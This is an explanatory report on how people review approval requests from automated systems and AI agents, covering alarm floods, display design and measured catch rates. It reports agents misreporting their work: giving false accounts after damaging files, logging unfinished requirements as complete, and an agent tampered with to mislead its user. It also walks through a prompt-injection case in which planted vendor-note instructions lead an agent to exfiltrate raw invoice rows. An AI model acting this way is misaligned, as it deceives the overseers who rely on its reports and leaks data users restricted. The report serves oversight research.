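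*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on a much narrower warning about a family of common painkillers, shown only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already taken a drug of this type, and the figures imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest. Most overrides therefore involved patients with prior use, which the system could have considered when deciding whether to interrupt. Suppressing every such alert still wouldn't necessarily be safe, since a patient who has taken a drug before may still be at risk from it.

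Override rates also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. These differences are lost in an overall average. The same filter may need different settings for different approvers.

There is less evidence on how the number of alerts affects attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards might both produce more alerts and tire nurses more, so the study cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference. The review also found only single-site tests of the main remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity or suppressing some automatically.

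### Alarm rates in control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants have set explicit limits on how many messages a person should receive. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines an alarm as a signal that requires action from the operator. It describes an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes.

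Emerson's table gives both targets and the levels at which a plant should take action:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

EEMUA, an industry association, publishes an influential guide with a stricter target for normal running. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles. About a third met the target for normal running, about a quarter had one or two alarms per ten minutes, and roughly 40% had more.

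These alarm limits don't directly translate to the number of approval requests a person can handle. An operator may have to diagnose the cause of an alarm, whereas an approver receives a specific proposal that could take seconds or an hour to check. Even for alarms, the limit depends on their difficulty. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

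Accidents can push the rate far beyond this. Before a 2022 fire that killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors in the response.

A daily average can conceal a flood like this. A plant with 200 alarms in one hour and almost none for the rest of the day would meet the target of 288. The board therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add to its alarm standard targets for each flood's duration, number of alarms and peak rate. The society agreed, according to the board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). An approval queue needs similar measures, because requests also tend to come in bursts when something goes wrong.

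### Combining requests and holding them back

Many alarms in a flood can be genuine, since one fault may set off dozens of them. Control-room software can group related alarms, show which one came first, or hide a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same tank has gone off. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* lists these techniques, as well as letting operators set an alarm aside temporarily. It adds that the plant needs controls to bring hidden alarms back when they become relevant.

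An approval system can combine requests in the same way. If bad weather forces four drones to change course, the operator could review the four detours together, with the shared reason stated once. But an approver who reviews requests as a group may approve an unusual action along with the ordinary ones. If an agent groups 50 file deletions and one of the files is a signed contract, the approver needs to be able to see that file separately and refuse its deletion.

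If the filter drops a request, the system either leaves the action blocked or lets it run without approval, so the approver no longer decides. Hiding an alarm, by contrast, only keeps the operator from learning about a problem. The filter can delay or combine requests because the approver still decides, but it cannot discard them.

The word "consent" can obscure the decisions software makes when it filters what a person reviews. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, asked drone experts to divide tasks between people and automation on a five-step scale. At the second step, software alerts the user to every abnormal reading. At the third, it picks a subset for the user to review and approve or dismiss. Cook and Smallman compare this third step to management by consent, but the user has consented only to how the system handles that subset,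 after the software alone decided that the other readings didn't matter.

### Choosing what to display at Mission Control

The designer of a filter also has to choose which facts to show about each request. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a test for this while working on displays for NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. Flight engineers there monitored the Space Shuttle's engines through crowded screens of pressures, temperatures and other readings. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, they might have little time to decide whether to stop it. Continuing could destroy the engine or even the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

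Under their test, an item is worth showing when its expected value for the decision exceeds the cost of the time spent reading it. The computer starts with a model that uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability of each fault. It then works out three things:

1. which action the engineer would choose without the item;
2. which action the engineer would choose after seeing it;
3. how good each action is expected to be, given all the evidence.

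The value of showing an item is the difference in expected value between the action the engineer would take after seeing it and the action they would take without it. If the item would not change the action, its value is zero, even if it is interesting. The computer then subtracts the loss caused by the delay while the engineer reads the item.

In the earlier payment example, a correct payment is worth $50 and a wrong one loses $1,000. An approver who saw only the supplier's name and the amount would put the chance of an error at 2% and approve. But the system's records also show that someone changed the supplier's bank details yesterday, which raises the chance to 30%. At 30%, approving has an expected value of −$265, while refusing is worth zero. Showing the change of bank details is worth $265, far more than a few seconds of the approver's time. The supplier's unchanged postal address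 would not affect the decision, so the system can leave it out.

This version assumes that the person would make the best decision from whatever they see. Horvitz and Barry also developed a version for people who might not, using a model of how a less experienced engineer would interpret the readings. Experts who trained new engineers built such models by removing from the expert model the distinctions that a trainee would miss. An item can then be worth showing to a trainee but not to an expert, or the reverse.

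An earlier version of the system, Vista-II, went into service at Mission Control in 1993. It listed possible faults by likelihood and recommended actions by expected value. The early Vista systems could also rank faults by the expected loss from delaying their review, much like the queue at the start of this section. The display could show more detail about an engine that seemed to be in trouble, but it kept each engine's readings in the same place on the screen and let engineers open any hidden information by hand.

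In 1995 the test was still in a prototype, where it highlighted the most valuable readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in their decisions. They acknowledge that building the models takes a lot of work and psychologists knew too little about how much clutter slows people down.

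### What a filter can hide

The test depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the model rates changed bank details as harmless, it will assign no value to showing them and leave them out. This is a particular problem for consent-based autonomy, where the approver is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. If the same model proposes an action and selects the evidence for it, the approver is least likely to see the relevant facts when the model is wrong. Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete, and wanted future systems to estimate when a person was likely to understand a situation better than the computer.

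A filter can also go wrong by judging facts one at a time. In the payment example, refusing becomes the better choice once the chance of an error passes about 4.8%. Suppose two warning signs each raise that chance from 2% to 4% alone, but raise it to 20% together. Neither sign would change the decision by itself, so a filter that considers them separately hides both, and the approver accepts a payment with an expected loss of $160. Checking every combination of facts would avoid this, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Horvitz and Barry suggest checking single items or preset groups as a shortcut, which can still miss such combinations.

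Showing the approver everything can also cause problems. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe early tests of two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but the simpler one, in which software had narrowed down the options, didn't give them enough detail to understand the problem fully. People in a hurry may not use all the information on the screen. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which pilots under time pressure relied on the most noticeable cues and made faster but less accurate decisions. Highlighting information can therefore influence a decision almost as much as hiding it.

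Sometimes the filter never receives the most important fact. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced hundreds of alarms, according to Cummings and colleagues, but nothing indicated that a relief valve had stuck open. At the Toledo refinery, a drum was overflowing with naphtha, a flammable liquid, when one of its gauges levelled off at about 67%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the plant had calibrated that gauge for a denser liquid, so its reading never reached the level for the most serious alarm. Two other instruments showed liquid at the top of their measuring range. A display that compared the three instruments could have shown that they disagreed, but ranking the alarms better would not have corrected the gauge.

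Keeping hidden information available, as Vista did, helps only an approver who already suspects that something is missing. Designers can also test a filter by sending approvers a small random sample of the requests and facts it would hide. If those items change the approvers' decisions, the filter is hiding too much.

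## What the approval request shows

Many agents depend on someone reading an approval request and judging it correctly. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions while the agent works.

To judge a request, the approver has to know what the user authorised, exactly what will happen if they approve it, and how the agent's earlier steps relate to it. An ordinary prompt shows only part of what will happen and leaves out the other two. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

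### Commands, descriptions and previews

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the approval request that OpenAI's coding agent Codex displayed when asked to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The request showed a script of several commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. A description of the change to the file would have fitted on one line. The prompt also included an option to allow the editing command without asking in future, although that command can change any file the agent has access to.

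Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because the approval request shows the exact command but not its effects. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, which the request doesn't show. A routine build command can run a script hidden in a third-party component, and that script can read the user's login keys.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Approval was automatic in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with at least six reports in both groups. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails. But the 80 automatic approvals suggest a limit to what better prompts can achieve, because a user who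 has switched the prompts off will not see the improvement.

A plain-language description is easier to read than a command, but if the agent writes it, the misunderstanding that led to the wrong action can also make the description wrong. Agents are also unreliable at reporting their own mistakes. Among reports of actual or demonstrated harm that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately said that no problems had occurred. A description is safer if the system generates it from the exact call that will run.

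A preview shows the approver the actual changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command immediately and continue working with the results. The user then reviews a list of files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes. Unlike the checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues studied, this is still consent, because the user's real files don't change until the user approves.

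The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents that could see what each command had changed undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, so it remained in the list of changes for the user to find. A user could miss it, especially in a long list.

Previews also work only for effects the system can hold back. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS has to request approval before it allows access to sensitive files. For an email, the preview is a draft with its recipient and attachments, but even a complete draft doesn't show where the information in an attachment came from.

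### When each step is allowed but the outcome is forbidden

That missing fact is the central problem in an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's external auditor "summary totals only". The agent then does the following:

1. It reads the invoices, which the task requires.
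2. It reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and as a result it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to read invoices, create files and send files to the auditor, so each step passes when checked alone. The approver sees a familiar recipient and an unremarkable file name. But sending this file would give the auditor the rows the user said must not leave.

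Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. Unlike a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, it isn't visible in the proposed action alone. The approver has to connect the action to earlier steps, so reading the final request more carefully doesn't help if it leaves those steps out.

A full history of events contains the answer, but the approver has to find the entry where the agent selected the raw rows and the entry where it wrote the file, then connect both to the pending email. The researchers' alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes this connection for the approver.

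A recorder outside the agent logs every action, and a tracker keeps a list of the sources behind each file. If the agent creates file z from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the tracker gives z all of their sources:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources behind z. Renaming the file or copying it through several others therefore doesn't hide where it came from. The rule is deliberately cautious, since z inherits the sources of every input, including any input the agent copied nothing from.

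The list of sources alone can't show whether the action in the invoice case is allowed, because a legitimate table of totals also comes from the raw rows. The system's monitor has to compare how the agent derived the file with the user's restriction. It then classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete, and the system does not treat it as safe.

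Four design principles determine what the approver sees:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The request quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
2. **Bind the request to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. **Compose the consequence.** A single statement connects the pending action to its history. In the example, it tells the approver that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer that material to the auditor.
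4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the events behind the statement, and the request marks any gaps in the evidence.

The request doesn't label the action a violation. The approver still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

### Testing four versions of a request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to test the ledger and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

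| Interface | What the approver sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Action details | Adds the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Adds the user's restriction and the full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
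| Ledger | Same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may not have helped at all. The evidence that it saved time is somewhat stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

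Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly with each step, so part of the drop in unsafe approvals may reflect greater general caution. At the error rate and dollar values from the earlier payment example, moving from the conventional prompt to the ledger would prevent another $6.17 in losses per request and cost another $2.86 in good payments refused. That leaves a gain of $3.31, minus the cost of 17 more seconds of the approver's time. This estimate assumes that the volunteers' error rates would stay the same if only 2% of requests were wrong instead of half, which is doubtful because people get used to approving.

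The ledger made no difference when a violation hinged on a dependency running through several steps, though these were some of the cases where approvers most needed help. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface, but the group is too small for a reliable comparison. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases and that approvers may need to see the chain of files step by step.

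The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequence. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor identified 107, missed seven and classed six as unknown. It found 95% of local violations but only 86% of cumulative ones, and that rate fell to 64% when part of the record was missing. If the monitor misses the raw rows, the approver may get a wrong but reassuring statement, which could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it. The researchers propose a study with deliberately wrong statements.

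They also used the monitor as a gate that blocked violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the attack runs ending in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A gate that can do this should probably block clear violations itself. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the unknown cases, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

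### Reasons and confidence labels

A request can also explain why the machine proposes an action. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a model with three levels of information that a machine should reveal: the proposed action, the reasoning behind it, and the expected outcome with its uncertainty. More of this information usually helps people use advice, but in some studies it made no difference or made them too ready to agree.

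In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored the vehicles and which conditions, such as rain, it had factored in.

With the extra information, students made fewer mistaken refusals, accepting about 91% of correct recommendations, up from 86%. They also decided about a second faster. But the catch rate in the earlier formula hardly changed, as they rejected 73% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 72% without the extra information. The display contained the evidence they needed, because a condition that the software had overlooked was missing from its graph.

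Some of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). These labels were accurate but brought no overall benefit. Students rejected 74% of wrong recommendations with the lower label and only 64% with the higher one. A confidence label can help an approver decide which requests to check first, but it contains no evidence about what is wrong with a particular request.

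A recommendation can also discourage checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task with and without recommendations. The recommendations led to better and faster choices but made students worse at telling whether the displayed information was accurate. Approvers always see a recommendation, because an approval request is a recommendation to act. They might be more critical if they studied the facts before seeing the proposal, but the extra information significantly improved the students' choices only when it came with a recommendation.

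### When explanations help people find errors

Explanations from language models can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw a different kind of explanation. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

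| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. In these figures, though, most of the additional answers people accepted were correct, and each group judged only about 100 wrong ones, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. For an approval request, the two-sided version looks better, because approving a harmful action often does more damage than refusing a good one.

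The type of task matters too. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%.

A language model's explanations helped people answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. People who saw the AI's answer and its explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. The explanations also raised the share of AI errors that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, still less than half. One plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question's wording, whereas a fluent account of a visual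 pattern is harder to check.

Even when people can check the reasoning, they may judge it by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound, and those who trusted it more found fewer errors.

### Assumptions and missing evidence

Explanations of an agent's work raise the same problem, because an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still execute a step badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 12 people each, using the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. Participants did most of their checking after the agent had finished, but they faced the same difficulty as an approver who has to review a long history.

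In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. The agent's log was long and repetitive, so small decisions like this were easy to miss. Some participants also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, rather than just accept or refuse. In the invoice example, the approver could then tell the agent to send a file of totals instead.

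The second experiment compared ways of summarising the log. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong result often said the process had seemed reasonable. The formats were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The list also took longer to review.

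For the final experiment, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271 with the log alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 72.9% to 77.1%. However, participants who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

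Green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The interface marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent logged it as complete, even if it wasn't. The ledger's separate recorder is meant to prevent this kind of error. Listing assumptions helps by showing the approver what the agent decided without asking, such as that the family were not Washington residents and so didn't qualify for the resident price.

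An accurate check mark can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which passed all the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A request that reports "all tests passed" should therefore list the requirements the tests did not cover.

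## How often approvers catch a wrong request

An approver can miss a wrong request by not reading it, or by reading it without seeing what is wrong. Someone who clicks "approve" while thinking about another task would miss even a command to delete the whole project. A careful reader would probably catch that command, but could still miss a payment to a changed bank account if the request showed only the supplier's name.

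The catch rate h reflects both problems. If an approver examines a share a of the wrong requests and recognises the error in a share d of those, then:

h = a · d

An approver who examines one request in five and recognises 70% of the errors in those requests catches 14% of all errors. So does an approver who examines every request but recognises only 14% of the errors. A better display that raised the share of errors recognised in examined requests by 20 percentage points would add 20 points to the catch rate of the approver who examines every request, but only 4 points to that of the approver who examines one in five.

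### Why approvers stop looking

Automation bias and habituation both make people examine fewer requests. Automation bias comes from trust in the machine, so new approvers can have it on their first day if they have heard that the agent is nearly always right. Habituation means that a person responds less to something that keeps recurring. An approver who distrusts the agent may still approve the fiftieth request unread, because the previous 49 looked much the same and were harmless.

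Automation bias also affects people who do check a request, because they may look only at the evidence the machine provides. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant had an agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, the shopping cart contained three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

When errors are rare, most of the warning signs an approver notices are in good requests. Suppose a request contains an odd detail that is ten times as common in wrong requests as in good ones. If half of all requests are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 91%. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 17%, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, it is about 1%. In the earlier payment example, refusing became the better choice once the chance of an error passed about 4.8%, so the approver should refuse the payment at 17%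 but approve it at 1%.

At 17%, though, five out of six odd details are harmless, so approvers may start to ignore them. Approvers may also never hear about the errors they let through, so they have little chance to correct the habit.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Professional pilots have the same trouble. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on route, altitude or speed. The pilots had to decide whether to accept the goals and actions the automation proposed. Each scenario contained a different conflict that gave them a reason to refuse or intervene.

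In some scenarios the goal itself was wrong. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) calls a goal inappropriate if it breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight, and impossible if it doesn't fit the aircraft's current state (for example, a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft).

In other scenarios the clearance was acceptable but the automation carried it out wrongly, by doing less than the pilot expected, doing more, or doing the task in an undesirable way. An AI agent can make either kind of mistake. The goal is wrong if the agent books a flight for a date the user mistyped, and the implementation is wrong if it books the right flight but also cancels the user's hotel.

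The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the wrong actions go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The way pilots monitor automation helps to explain this. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all the instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works if the automation does too little, because the expected change is missing. If the automation makes the expected change and another one as well, the reading the pilot checks looks right, and the pilot has no reason to look further.

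Olson gives the example of a late change of runway:

1. Air traffic control moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer.
2. The computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile.
3. The pilot confirms that the new runway appears on the display, but often doesn't check the altitude limits.
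4. The controllers still expect the aircraft to observe those limits, and it fails to do so.

In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson attributes this to the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In Olson's research, pilots whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them than pilots who entered clearances by hand. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, the pilots with automatic loading responded late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand may have given the other pilots a reason to compare it with their current one.

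Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet gained enough practical experience to make up for it.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that pilots' high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection of conflicts, but so did their low trust in the automation. Telling approvers to be suspicious is therefore unlikely to be enough if they can't predict what the machine will do. These pilots also met a conflict in every scenario, far more often than they would in normal flying, where errors are rare and pilots would have even less reason to look for them.

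### One dangerous command in a coding session

The 13.6% catch rate used in the payment example comes from an experiment that tested a much simpler kind of error. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested its auto-mode classifier on the same commands.

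Anthropic's published counts imply the following results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points.

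Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, although people who get through 50 prompts may also be faster and less careful than others. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

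The staged setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and might have assumed that the commands would do no real harm. But people may take more care than usual when they know they're being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real mistakes. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands the testers refused, so it gives only one of the two error rates in the earlier formula.

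Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It built the classifier, commissioned the comparison and published it in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement also promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude working for hours. The counts may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the experiment, preferably with people working on their own projects. The classifier's 89% applies only to the commands in this experiment. Yang and colleagues found that automatic checkers miss far more when the user hasn't stated the limits of a task.

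Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

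### What a 97% approval rate can show

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, while acknowledging that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate depends on how many requests are wrong as well as on how carefully people read them:

approval rate = 1 − p·h − (1 − p)·f

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well an approver catches wrong requests. Suppose 2% of requests are wrong. An approver who refuses all of these and 1% of the good ones approves about 97% of the total. An approver who reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random has about the same approval rate, but catches only about 3% of the wrong ones.

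Developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review approval requests less closely, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). This may be reasonable if they can stop a mistake in time, but watching doesn't help when an action takes effect at once. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no systematic way to find mistakes afterwards.

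A change in the approval rate is somewhat more informative than the rate alone. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The study's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments favours habituation over the possibility that they had learned the agents' code was good. However, better code would also need fewer comments, so a stronger test would compare the approvals with defects found later.

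*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. A program that offers to stop asking because the user approved the last 20 requests could be giving the agent more freedom just when the user has stopped reading them.

Many users have switched the approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. Zhong and colleagues found that people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In a session without prompts, users catch no wrong actions before they run. If users caught 13.6% of wrong actions in the other three-quarters of sessions, and wrong actions were equally common in both kinds of session, they would catch about 10% overall.

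### Other studies of people supervising agents

Independent experiments have found higher catch rates, but under easier conditions. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers in the ledger study refused 45% of unsafe requests, but half the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

Yan tested three permission systems and recorded how often people refused an action that went beyond their request when a prompt showed it to them. They refused 60% of these actions with one system, 54% with another and 33% with the third, where people had written their own rules. People using the third system saw only the actions that their rules had marked "ask", so the comparison can't show that writing rules made them less careful.

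*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder situation, in which someone had tampered with an agent so that it misled its own user. Each of the 303 participants completed three realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email. They then answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the problem.

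The participants were working with an agent rather than approving each of its actions, so these aren't strictly catch rates. The study is still useful because it compared warnings that made people look with tasks that made errors easier or harder to recognise. In one group, which had a small reminder beside every answer, 20% noticed something. In another, which got an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% did.

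The interruption helped most when participants could check the result easily:

| Task | Noticed with a general warning | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

In the email and travel tasks, most people still couldn't tell that anything was wrong, even after the alert prompted them to look. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact gains are uncertain. The alert also depended on the system having already identified which outputs were suspicious.

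Before the tasks, about three-quarters of the participants said they often checked an AI's work, but they were no more likely than the rest to notice a problem. One admitted that they "only checked the first few things" and trusted the agent once those were correct.

Li and colleagues also argue that technical expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts focus on the quality of the result and stop questioning how the agent produced it. With only the general warning, 6.8% of the technical experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants. That gap is too small to establish that expertise does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

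### Sending fewer requests

If habituation is the problem, the obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where its commands can't affect the rest of the computer, and require approval only when it needs to act outside it. Some coding agents already do this, as Wang and colleagues describe in their review of approval designs.

Anthropic's experiment suggests a limit to what fewer prompts can achieve. Even near the start of a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and in the payment example, asking for approval was worthwhile only if the catch rate was above about 22%. Fewer prompts might raise the catch rate further over weeks or months, as old habits fade. They would also give users less reason to turn approval off.

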